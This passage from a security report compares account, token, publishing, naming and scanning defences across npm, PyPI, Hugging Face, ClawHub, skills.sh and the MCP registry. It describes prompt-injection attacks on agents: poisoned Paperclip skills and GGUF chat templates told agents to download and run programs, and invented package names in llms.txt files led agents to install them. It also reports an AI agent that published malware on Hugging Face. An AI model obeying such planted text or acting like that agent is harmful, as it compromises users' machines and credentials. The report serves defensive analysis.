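npm has since added a delay that suits this case. From June 2026, when someone changes the email address of a high-impact account or uses a recovery code on it, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours, according to GitHub (2026). The registry's record of axios 1.14.1 shows that the attacker had already replaced the maintainer's address with a Proton Mail one. Under the new rule the account could probably not have published that night, assuming npm classed it as high-impact. An attacker who knows the rule can leave the address alone, but the real owner then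 keeps getting npm's warnings.

### Tokens that expire and do less

An unattended build system cannot tap a security key, so maintainers give it a token, a string that stands in for a login. npm's "classic" tokens gave broad access to an account and lasted until someone revoked them. After the Shai-Hulud worm, npm made new tokens with publishing rights expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). npm revoked the last classic tokens on 9 December 2025.

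An expiry date would have helped Cooper, whose token had sat in an old repository. It helps much less against a worm, which can use a token as soon as it finds one.

Maintainers complained loudly about the change. In *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, Gooding (2026) reports that some had to log in again every two hours even to install private packages, until npm extended sessions to twelve hours. Others could not publish despite having valid tokens. The command-line tools for managing the new tokens came out on the day the old tokens stopped working, which left almost no time to switch.

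Adam Jones, who spoke for people with many packages, objected that both of npm's recommended replacements for its old tokens scaled badly. Short-lived tokens had to be renewed separately for each repository. Trusted publishing, which doesn't use stored tokens, needed manual setup on the website for each package and couldn't publish a package for the first time. npm added bulk setup in February 2026, two months after it had revoked the old tokens. A hub planning a similar change should build the bulk tools first, since the accounts of people with the most packages most need protecting.

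Some of the newer npm tokens skip the second authentication factor so that builds can publish unattended. Someone who stole one could also use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer, and so keep control after the owner revoked the stolen one. npm announced an end to this on 8 July 2026 in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). These tokens can no longer create or delete tokens, change a package's maintainers or alter its trusted publishing settings. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) confirms that these actions now require a person with a second factor.

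The thief can still publish a malicious version directly. npm aims to prevent this in January 2027. After that, a token that skips the second factor will work only for reading private packages and submitting versions that a maintainer must approve.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored publishing token, so an attacker who searches the repository's secrets won't find one. The maintainer first tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a short-lived signed statement identifying both. The registry checks the signature and confirms that the repository and workflow match those the maintainer registered. If they do, it gives the job a short-lived credential to publish the package.

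PyPI launched the method in April 2023 (*Introducing Trusted Publishers*, 2023). RubyGems followed that December, the Rust registry crates.io and npm in July 2025, and NuGet in September 2025. More than 50,000 PyPI projects now use it, but they accounted for just over 20% of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025.

Trusted publishing also leaves older publishing methods enabled unless a maintainer disables them. npm accepts the chosen workflow "in addition to traditional authentication methods", and disallowing tokens is a separate setting. Axios used trusted publishing for its main line, including release 1.14.0, but the attacker published 1.14.1 from the maintainer's account. The older 0.x line still relied on a long-lived token. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) discusses the same weakness.

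TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, used trusted publishing, had no long-lived npm token to steal and had two-factor authentication on every maintainer's account, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that an attacker still published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on 11 May 2026.

The attacker proposed a change to the project, which anyone may do. The proposal set off a workflow that ran the attacker's code with some of the project's privileges, and the code left poisoned files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded those files. The attacker's code then read the identity token from the machine's memory and published to npm without going through the project's own publishing step.

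The TanStack attack showed that npm's trusted publishing credentials can be exfiltrated, although GitHub had advertised that they "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Their short life hardly matters to an attacker whose code is already running inside the build. In June 2026 GitHub changed the defaults that allow this kind of attack, so that workflows with privileges no longer fetch an outsider's code in the commonly exploited cases, and less trusted workflows can't write to the shared cache.

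Gooding reports that before the TanStack attack, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, declined to recommend trusted publishing for critical projects, partly because npm then had no way to require a second factor at the moment of release. That gap is a good reason to add a human check but a weak reason to keep stored tokens, which would have let the Shai-Hulud attacker in more easily than anything at TanStack.

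### Signed attestations of origin

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository and workflow that produced a package. Anyone who checks it can detect a package that an attacker built on another computer and passed off as the project's own. npm adds an attestation automatically when a public project uses trusted publishing from GitHub Actions or GitLab, but not yet from CircleCI. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 included one.

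TanStack's malicious packages all had valid attestations, which CybelAngel calls the first documented case on npm. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind the standard that npm's attestations follow, explains that the attestations were accurate. They identified TanStack's own workflow, which was running when the attacker signed the packages, but the malicious code was in that workflow too.

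A missing attestation can be better evidence than one that is present. The npm record for axios 1.14.0 listed GitHub Actions as the publisher, while the record for 1.14.1 listed a personal account with a new email address. npm had both facts at 00:21 and could have held 1.14.1 for review.

Nicholas Zakas, who created the code-checking tool ESLint, argues for checks of this kind. He compares them to card companies' checks for unusual purchases, which assume that some cards will always be stolen. According to Gooding's summary, his proposals include questioning releases from unusual places and allowing new install scripts only in major versions. The install-script rule might have missed axios, because the axios package gained no install script of its own, only a dependency that had one.

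### Staged publishing

npm launched staged publishing on 22 May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. A build system uploads the new version to a queue, where nobody can install it. A maintainer then reviews it on the website or the command line and approves it with a second factor. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing and setting the workflow to "stage-only", so that npm rejects any attempt by the workflow to publish directly.

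With that setting, the TanStack attacker could have queued 84 versions but released none of them unless a maintainer approved the unplanned releases. The setting would stop a worm with a stolen build token in the same way. It doesn't protect a maintainer who approves everything out of habit, and one who is expecting a release that day could approve a poisoned build.

The axios case is harder, because npm also lets a person with a second factor publish from their own computer without staging. The attacker had access to the account and had somehow got past the second factor, which is all they would have needed to stage and approve a version too. A security key that the owner must physically touch would make both routes harder for someone controlling the computer remotely, though a patient attacker could wait for the owner to touch it for another reason.

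Staging was optional at first. Since 3 September 2026, new trusted publishing configurations have permitted only staging unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing, and maintainers can't approve a version until npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Older configurations keep their old behaviour, so the established projects with the most users may be the last to benefit unless their maintainers change the setting.

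### What the AI hubs offer

**Hugging Face** has most of these tools but requires few of them. Its *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* page describes the second factor as optional and mentions only codes from an app. In *Passkey authentication* (juhoinkinen, 2025), a user was still asking about passkeys on the company's forum in December 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, only organisations on a paid plan can require their members to use a second factor.

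Hugging Face's personal tokens stay valid until someone revokes them. A "write" token covers every repository its owner can change, including those of the owner's organisations. For production use, the company's *User access tokens* recommends "fine-grained" tokens, which a user can limit to particular models. In July 2026 the company added presets, including "Full Access", that make fine-grained tokens easier to create. According to its *Tokens Management*, paid organisations can refuse the broad tokens, but the default is to accept both kinds.

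When a user has lost both their password and their second factor, Hugging Face support accepts a personal access token as proof of identity. This rule is worth reconsidering because a thief may have such a token. Support staff may ask for more proof, but npm has spent 2026 making sure that thieves can't use a stolen token to take over an account. Hugging Face does let anyone who finds a leaked token cancel it immediately, even if they don't own the account. After an attack like Shai-Hulud, which posted stolen secrets in public, volunteers could cancel thousands of tokens in an afternoon.

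Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) introduced trusted publishing on 8 June 2026. Trusted publishing issues a credential that lasts 60 minutes and can change only one Hugging Face repository, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*. It works with any build service that can issue the standard signed statement, including Amazon's and Google's clouds, whereas npm supports only three services. This matters for models because many developers train them on rented cloud machines. A maintainer can also restrict publishing to one branch and one workflow. The documentation recommends this restriction but does not require it. If a maintainer names only the source repository, every workflow in it can publish.

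**ClawHub** relies on GitHub accounts, so GitHub's rules apply to its publishers. However, GitHub requires a second factor from people who contribute code on GitHub, and someone can upload a skill to ClawHub from a folder on their own computer, so some publishers may not be required to have one. It is unknown whether ClawHub itself checks for a second factor.

According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, trusted publishing is available for plugins, which contain code, but not for skills. It works only from GitHub Actions, only after a first release by the ordinary route, and only when someone starts the workflow by hand. A plugin project that releases automatically whenever it tags a new version still needs a stored token, as does the ready-made workflow for skills. ClawHub holds back every new version while it runs automated security checks, but it does not ask the maintainer to confirm that they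 intended the release.

Vercel's **skills.sh** has no publisher accounts to steal. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, it lists public skills that people install with its command-line tool and links each one to its source repository. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation points out that trusted publishing does not apply to an index that hosts no files, because nobody logs in to publish there. The risk is on GitHub instead, where anyone who can change the author's repository can change the skill, and skills.sh cannot require the author to use a security key or a second reviewer.

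The MCP registry, the official list of tool servers, is still in preview. It stores descriptions of servers, while the programs usually sit on npm, PyPI or a similar service. A publisher therefore has two sets of credentials to protect. An attacker with the registry login could point a familiar name at a different program, and an attacker with the npm account could replace the program without changing the listing.

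Publishers to the Model Context Protocol registry can prove who they are through a GitHub login, a GitHub workflow or a cryptographic key tied to their web domain. The workflow option doesn't require storing a secret for the registry. The project warns that a registry token for an organisation can overwrite every server under its name, and that by default anyone who can write to the repository can access the stored secret behind that token. It advises publishers to use GitHub's settings to require human approval, which is close to staged publishing, but the registry does not enforce this.

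| Control | Hugging Face | ClawHub | skills.sh | MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second factor | Optional; paid organisations can require it | GitHub's rules; any further check unknown | No publisher account; GitHub's rules cover the source | GitHub's rules for GitHub logins; unknown for domain keys |
| Phishing-resistant key | Unknown; instructions cover app codes only | Available through GitHub; not known to be required | Available through GitHub; not known to be required | Available through GitHub; not known to be required |
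| Tokens | Last until revoked; narrow ones optional | Stored token for skills; lifetime unknown | None needed | Expire; an organisation's token covers all its servers |
| Trusted publishing | Optional since June 2026 | Optional, plugins only | Not applicable | Optional, through GitHub Actions |
| Signed attestation of origin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for listings; the package's own registry may have one |
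| Maintainer approves each release | Unknown | Automated checks only | Not applicable; authors can set up review on GitHub | Optional, through GitHub's settings |

Staged publishing would suit skills even better than it suits packages. Many skills are a few pages of text, so a maintainer can read the whole change before approving it and would have a fair chance of noticing a new "prerequisite". Nobody can review a model's weights by reading them, but a model's maintainer could still say whether anyone had meant to release a new version that day. That would be enough to stop a thief who has only a stolen build token.

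Teams that save copies of a model many times during training would find it tiresome to approve every upload. Hugging Face could require approval only for the version that users receive by default, starting with the most downloaded models. npm applied its 72-hour delay to high-impact accounts first, and Hugging Face could likewise require security keys from a few thousand people before asking anything of the other 18 million.

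## Checking new publishers and copied names

Security keys and short-lived tokens don't stop an attacker who publishes from their own account. Accounts on npm, PyPI, Hugging Face and ClawHub are free. But nobody has a reason to install a stranger's work, so the attacker usually uses a name that people or programs already trust.

The oldest method is typosquatting, which means registering a name that someone could type by mistake or misread as a popular one. On hubs where people browse, the attacker can also copy the original's description. Other attacks don't rely on imitation. The attacker registers a name that its owner has given up, or one that an AI system invented, and waits for a program to request it.

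### The fake OpenAI model of May 2026

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a copy at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which it analysed in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

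The copy reproduced OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's PDF. The one difference was that it told users to download the repository and run a file called `start.bat` or `loader.py`. The Python file printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord logins. On other systems it failed silently.

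In under 18 hours the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, because all but ten of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns. Of these, 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits.

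There is less evidence about the downloads. They averaged almost four a second, a lot for an unknown publisher, and a script can download a public model repeatedly without logging in. But a model at the top of the list also attracts real visitors, and nobody has established how many of them ran the file.

Ranking by popularity is dangerous because attackers can fake popularity. An attacker needed only easily obtained downloads and fewer than 700 likes, nearly all apparently fake, to get the most visible position on the site. A trending list is especially easy to manipulate because it rewards recent activity, which gives established models little advantage over a new one. Once the fake was at the top, its download count also reassured cautious users who checked whether other people had used it.

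Package registries have less experience with this problem because users install most packages by exact name or as a dependency of another package, rather than choosing them from a ranking. Rankings matter far more on a model hub, and also on an agent hub if agents search it and take a top result.

Hugging Face could have counted likes only from accounts with some history, or noticed that hundreds of similarly named accounts had liked one new repository. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. If Hugging Face had caught those six, it could have blocked the new repository when it was uploaded.

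### ClawHavoc and the one-week rule

The ClawHavoc campaign needed far less disguise. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and a human researcher validated each finding. Koi judged 341 of the skills (12%) malicious and attributed 335 of those to that campaign. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824.

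OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* records 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. At the time, ClawHub required only that a publisher have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News (2026), so an attacker could open an account and wait. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that researchers at Acronis traced 575 malicious skills to only 13 accounts.

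Koi's list of names helps show which checks would have worked. Only 29 of the skills imitated ClawHub's own name, with spellings such as clawhubb and cllawhub, and one was called clawhub. Most of the others offered something people might search for, including 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities. The attackers published many of these repeatedly. For example, about two dozen were named wallet-tracker followed by five random characters.

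A misspelling check would therefore have caught less than a tenth of the campaign. A check for near-identical listings could have caught most of it, even if no one had identified the malware, because honest authors rarely need to publish two dozen copies of the same tool, such as a wallet tracker.

ClawHub has since added scanning and tightened its entry rule. According to an error message quoted in an April publishing guide on ClawHub, publishers need a GitHub account at least 14 days old. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* now forbids publishing large numbers of near-identical skills, inflating install counts and opening new accounts to evade a ban. It allows large catalogues if the listings are distinct, maintained and used by real people.

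ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of such abuse. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a publisher who crosses a threshold can get an automatic warning, and ClawHub may act against the account if it is still over the threshold after a deadline. That seems fair to an overenthusiastic publisher, but it is too slow to stop a campaign that uploads 386 skills in three days, so ClawHub has to rely on its scanners for that.

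### Skills that changed after people had installed them

A check on arrival would have found nothing wrong with the Paperclip skills that appeared on skills.sh in July 2026. Paperclip is an AI tool with its own skills, published on GitHub by the organisation paperclipai. On 2 July an attacker created an organisation called getpaperclipai and copied the whole project into it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened next.

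By 5 July the copied skills were getting installs on skills.sh and were still identical to the originals. Six days later the attacker added a malicious setup guide to seven places in the repository. In the guide, the attacker told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and warned them against the real Paperclip package on npm. The main skill files looked harmless because they only referred agents to the guide if Paperclip needed installing.

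On the day of the change, the leading skill ranked eighth on the site's 24-hour trending list. The family stayed popular through July and showed more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed it after a report from Zenity Labs. That total combines installs of several skills that referred to one another, so one user could account for many installs. The number of victims is unknown.

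The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Outsiders spotted the first in under two hours and the second in under one, while the skills stayed up in malicious form for three weeks. This is unusually good evidence for comparing the two kinds of hub, because the same attacker used both to steal the same kinds of credentials. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the packages contained recognisable malware and the skills contained only a paragraph of instructions. PyPI also recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, despite the quick detection.

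An operator can respond by tying a skill's popularity to the content that earned it. If a new skill's setup instructions change, the hub could take it off the trending list until someone has reviewed the change. This is harder for skills.sh than for ClawHub, because skills.sh would have to fetch each listed skill from GitHub regularly and compare it with the last copy.

### Names that their owners gave up

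Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner and name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) uses the invented example DentalAI/toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its organisation, a stranger can register the name DentalAI and upload a malicious model called toothfAIry. Any program that still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry will then download the stranger's model.

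Transferring a model is more dangerous than deleting it because programs that use the old address keep working. Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves its model to the Dentalligence organisation and deletes the DentalAI organisation. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nobody has to update their programs. If a stranger then registers DentalAI and uploads a model under the same name, the redirect stops working and the old address leads to the stranger's model.

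Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, tested this on two commercial services. They found models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under each name. When they deployed the models, the shells gave them access to the machines. In Google's case, this was a container with limited access to other resources.

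Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could register. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily and blocking models whose owners no longer existed. But the scans protect only Google's customers, and the underlying risk remained when the two published in September.

npm learned about abandoned names in 2016, when a developer deleted a tiny package called left-pad and broke software builds around the world. It now restricts the deletion of packages that others depend on. PyPI has long let anyone register the name of a deleted project, though it does not let them reuse the filenames of old releases. Hugging Face could adopt npm's rule only in part, since its poor dependency records would make it hard to tell whether a deletion was safe. Download counts would be a rough substitute.

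### Names from invented or outdated instructions

A language model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist because the name sounds plausible. If several users get the same invented name, an attacker can register it and wait for them to install the package, without imitating an existing package or publisher. A person might notice that the package was published only yesterday, but an agent with permission to run commands may install it immediately.

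The wrong name can also come from a company's own website. Many sites now publish a file called `llms.txt`, which describes their content for AI systems. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 6,214 domains belonging to large companies, defence contractors and technology firms. On 120 of them (about 2%), these files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. AI may have invented some of the names, while others were probably typing errors or left over from renamed projects.

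The researchers registered some of the packages and added code that alerted them to each installation. The first alert from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents Claude, Codex and Hermes all installed such packages.

A registry is better placed than anyone to find these gaps because it receives the requests for packages that do not exist. It could reserve any missing name that many different users request, at least until a person has checked who wants to register it. This would inconvenience a few honest developers who choose a reserved name.

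Attackers can reserve names too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty packages holding names for possible future attacks. Web addresses have the same weakness, and no hub can reserve them. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that domains used as examples in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub now lead to scams.

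### What operators can require, and what it costs

The established services differ more in their rules on names than in their rules on people:

| Measure | npm | PyPI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | None known; verified email required | None known; verified email and second factor required | None that stopped a fresh account in November 2026 |
| Organisations | Package names can include the owner | Staff approve organisations, but package names do not include them | Every model name includes the owner |
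| Reserved names | Modules built into Node.js | Modules in Python's standard library | Unknown |
| Similarity check | Rejects names that differ from an existing one only in punctuation, unless they include the owner | Ignores case and punctuation, and treats some confusable characters as identical | Owners' names must be unique, but two owners can use the same model name |
| Limit on new uploads | Unknown | Limits how fast one account can create projects | Unknown |
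| Delay before ranking | None known | None known | None that stopped the fake OpenAI model |
| Name after deletion | Available again, but npm restricts deletion | Available again | Available again, as of September 2025 |

A minimum **account age** delays honest newcomers by a few days but does little to stop a patient attacker. In late 2026 somebody created 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that advertised fake game cheats and led visitors through GitHub to malware. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports the investigation by JFrog, a software security company. The campaign's 1,559 GitHub repositories belonged to accounts registered in mid-November, and the newest wave appeared at the end of the month. ClawHub's 14-day rule would have delayed those accounts by a few days at most.

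The Spaces belonged to 175 older Hugging Face accounts, most of them created in 2025, and JFrog believes the attackers had hijacked some of them. Even a six-month waiting period would probably have let most of the accounts through. The attackers' GitHub accounts had also given one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository.

An account's record on the hub is better evidence of trustworthiness than its age. A hub could let newcomers publish at once but ignore their likes and keep their uploads out of recommendations until established users have used something they made. The record must follow the account when its name changes. In November 2026, an AI agent used a new account to post a credential stealer on Hugging Face, disguised as a version of the Llama model. Five hours later, the same account posted another malicious model under a new name, according to ThreatRoundup's *An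 AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

**Verified organisations** would help users recognise fakes like the OpenAI model. Its address showed that Open-OSS had published it, but users had to know that OpenAI's account was called openai. A mark beside OpenAI's real account would show them the difference, and a hub could give agents the same information in machine-readable form.

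Checking organisations takes staff time, and small developers without a mark may unfairly look suspicious. Staff also have to check more than whether an organisation controls a web domain. The Paperclip attacker owned getpaperclipp.com, so they could have passed a domain check unless staff noticed that the domain was not Paperclip's.

**Reserving names** is easy if the operator starts with its own. ClawHub should not have let attackers call a skill "clawhub". According to OpenClaw, ClawHub now stops publishers from choosing labels such as "official", "verified" and "staff-pick" as topics for their skills, and only the owner of @openclaw can publish a plugin whose name begins with it. Names of other people's products are harder to reserve because two projects may have a fair claim to the same word. ClawHub asks claimants for public proof, and its staff decide.

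Similarity checks work best on package names. An operator can hold a new name if adding, removing or changing one letter would turn it into the name of a very popular package. Many honest projects also have short names one letter apart, so a hub should review such names instead of rejecting them automatically.

Comparing names works poorly for models because people often publish smaller or converted versions of a well-known model under its original name, and a ban on repeated names would stop that useful work. Hugging Face could compare model cards instead. If a card copies OpenAI's text but belongs to a different owner and adds an instruction to run a program, a person should review it before it appears in any ranking. A label linking to the original would be enough for most honest copies.

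How well **upload limits** work depends on how attackers spread their uploads across accounts. If ClawHub had allowed each account five new skills a day, the attackers would have needed 26 accounts to publish 386 skills in three days. That would have inconvenienced them and given the operator more accounts to connect. On GitHub, the game-cheat attackers used almost one account per repository, so a limit on each account would have made no difference. GitHub would have had to notice similar repositories appearing every half minute.

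The limit would burden people with large collections, who would need a way to request a higher one. PyPI has gone further in emergencies. In March 2024, it stopped accepting new users and new projects for about ten hours to stop a flood of malware. Existing maintainers could still publish updates, which makes this kind of pause easier to tolerate than a complete shutdown.

**Delayed entry to rankings** would have kept the fake OpenAI model off the trending list. The model reached first place in under 18 hours, and it was removed before a two-day wait would have ended. But people use the list to find models released that day, so a wait would make it less useful. Hugging Face could exempt publishers with a verified identity or a long record, which would have let the real Privacy Filter appear on the list immediately.

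A delay does not help much if the first page already favours new uploads. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's `explore` command lists the newest skills first unless the user chooses another order. A malicious skill that passes the automated checks is therefore shown to users immediately, without needing fake installs. Sorting by installs would make inflated counts a problem again, so a short delay is better for this list. The Paperclip skills would have outlasted any short delay, and only a new delay after each major change would have affected them.

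Permanently retiring used names brings the most benefit for the effort and drawbacks involved. A hub has to store a list of used names and refuse them to new owners. Some good names become unavailable, and an owner who deletes an account by mistake needs a way to recover it. An operator worried about running out of names could retire only those that people had downloaded from.

Programs that request a retired name should get an error. GitHub does this for actions, the reusable components of its automated workflows. If somebody renames the repository that hosts an action, workflows that use the old name fail, according to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*. This inconveniences maintainers, who have to update their files. Hugging Face can keep its more convenient redirects for models as long as nobody else can ever register the old owner's name.

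## Scanning packages, model files and datasets

An attacker with an old account and an original name can get past the checks on newcomers, so hubs also inspect the files. A scanner can search a package for suspicious code in seconds. The registries' main problem with scanning has been false alarms, because almost all uploads are harmless.

### Why PyPI gave up its first scanner

PyPI introduced experimental malware checks in 2020 and dropped them two years later because they raised too many false alarms. For *Bad Snakes*, a 2023 study, researchers interviewed administrators and maintainers and tested several detection tools, including PyPI's own checks. The administrators considered even a false alarm rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000 harmless releases, too high.

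Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories*, a plain summary of the same research, concludes that "false positive rates matter more than false negative rates", meaning that false alarms are a bigger problem for a registry than missed malware. Many researchers, however, design detectors to catch nearly everything and accept a false alarm rate that looks low, such as 5%. The interviews covered only a few people, but simple arithmetic supports Chainguard's conclusion.

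The calculation needs three numbers. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of uploads that are malicious. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of malicious uploads that the scanner flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of good uploads that it leaves alone, so the false alarm rate is 1 − *c*. The share of alarms that are true is then:

**true share = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))**

The numerator counts malicious uploads the scanner flags, and the denominator adds the harmless ones it flags by mistake. When malware is rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

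PyPI received 3.9 million files in 2025, about 10,700 a day. A scanner with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag over 100 files a day, which would take about 18 hours to review at ten minutes each. PyPI's administrators handled just over 2,000 malware reports that year, or five or six a day.

Suppose those reports correspond to 2,000 malicious files. This is a rough guess, since one report can cover several files and some reports are wrong. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious files produces 1,800 true alarms a year and about 39,000 false ones, so 4.4% of its alarms are true. Catching all 2,000 would increase that share only to 4.9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01%, while still catching 90%, would increase it to 82%.

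At PyPI's present size, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would mean about one needless review a day, which seems manageable. The administrators' demand makes more sense if the scanner blocks releases automatically, because it would then delay about one legitimate update a day.

Registries can also tolerate scans that miss some malware, because users and outside researchers keep looking for it after publication. A model hub that shows scan results beside each file can tolerate fewer misses, because someone who sees a malicious file marked as safe may open it when they would otherwise have distrusted it.

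### Five malicious models among 226,310 repositories

Malicious models are even rarer than malicious packages. The scan of Hugging Face in November 2026 found five malicious repositories among the 226,310 that held GGUF files, or about one in 45,000. A scanner that caught all five but had a false alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag about 226 harmless repositories, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

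According to the formula, even a scanner that misses nothing needs a false alarm rate about as low as the prevalence for half of its alarms to be true. For these files, that rate is about 0.002%.

One person could review 226 repositories in about a week, so an operator could manage a one-time search of this kind. Putting a warning on all 226 without a review would be much worse, because their owners would lose users and visitors would learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

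According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five models. The attackers had changed the conversation template. Loading the files runs no code, so there was no dangerous function call to find.

In two of the models, the template made every answer begin with a command. A user who pasted it into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would start the program hidden behind the weights. The other three were meant for AI agents. When a user's message contained "What is", their templates inserted an instruction to download and run a script.

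Root0ne's free scanner, gguf-radar, looks for these problems by reading the template and checking for data after the last array of weights, where a normal file ends. Honest uploaders have little reason to put anything there, so this check should raise few false alarms. The tool can also rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged.

The account that uploaded the first two models gave them clean templates at first and added the command on 26 November. A hub therefore has to check every change, as with the Paperclip skills.

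### How a pickle scanner reads a file

Loading a pickle runs the instructions in it, but Python's `pickletools` module can list them without running any. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that uses this module to extract the names of all imported functions. The scanner compares them with lists of safe and unsafe imports, shows them beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

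This method is safe and fairly quick, but a function's name reveals little about how a file uses it. The usual example is `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. It can fetch a function that runs system commands, but ordinary models also need it. JFrog (2025) describes an image-recognition model whose file scanners marked as unsafe, although it uses `getattr` only to fetch the function that runs the model on a picture.

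*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in Hugging Face models, none of them malicious. JFrog examined every model that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog has an interest in that figure because it sells a scanner marketed as raising fewer false alarms, but the independent `getattr` result makes the figure believable.

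Another 28,000 models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. A user who sees this label on well-known models will probably ignore it on a bad one.

Lists of forbidden functions also miss attacks. Python has a huge number of libraries, and a function with a harmless name may lead to a dangerous one several steps later. Every new library version can add more such functions. Hugging Face does not audit Python packages to find them and describes its lists as maintained in a "best-effort manner". JFrog found a model that would run malicious code when loaded, but scanners had marked it as safe because the function it imported was not on their lists.

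A scanner can also fail because it reads a file differently from the program that loads it. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had escaped PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, part of the cause was that PickleScan first checked whether a file was valid, while the loader runs each instruction as it reads it. The models looked more like tests than a real attack. Hugging Face removed them quickly, and developers changed PickleScan to handle such files better.

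Developers can fix each such difference once they know about it, but loading software keeps changing. Hubs should therefore fail any file that a scanner cannot fully read. They should also retest their scanners whenever a popular library changes how it loads models.

### Allow-lists and closer analysis

An operator can list the few functions that a model needs and reject everything else, instead of listing dangerous functions. This handles unknown attacks better, since a new dangerous function is forbidden until someone permits it. However, it is hard to write a list that doesn't break legitimate models. Hugging Face's documentation proposes a simple version, which would flag any pickle that imports something not listed in a file of permitted imports.

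*PickleBall* (2025) builds such lists automatically. It analyses a machine-learning library's source code to find which functions the library's models need, then blocks all others while a model loads. In a test on 82 malicious and 255 good files, it stopped every malicious file but let only 79.8% of the good ones load. A hub therefore could not simply reject whatever the list doesn't cover, but it could use the list to decide which files need a closer look.

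PickleBall's lists of permitted functions need upkeep, because a library update may require new functions. PickleBall may also permit an attacker's own function if the attacker has taken over the library. Even an accurate list cannot rule out harmful combinations of permitted functions.

Closer analysis examines how a file uses its functions. Zhao and colleagues converted a pickle's instructions back into readable Python, then traced where data went. For example, their system checked whether a model read details of the computer and passed them to a function that sends data over the internet. This would let a model use `getattr` for ordinary purposes without being flagged.

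The system ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial technology company Ant Group. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Some were researchers' demonstrations, while others stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control. The number of malicious models it missed is unknown, because nobody knew how many the hub contained.

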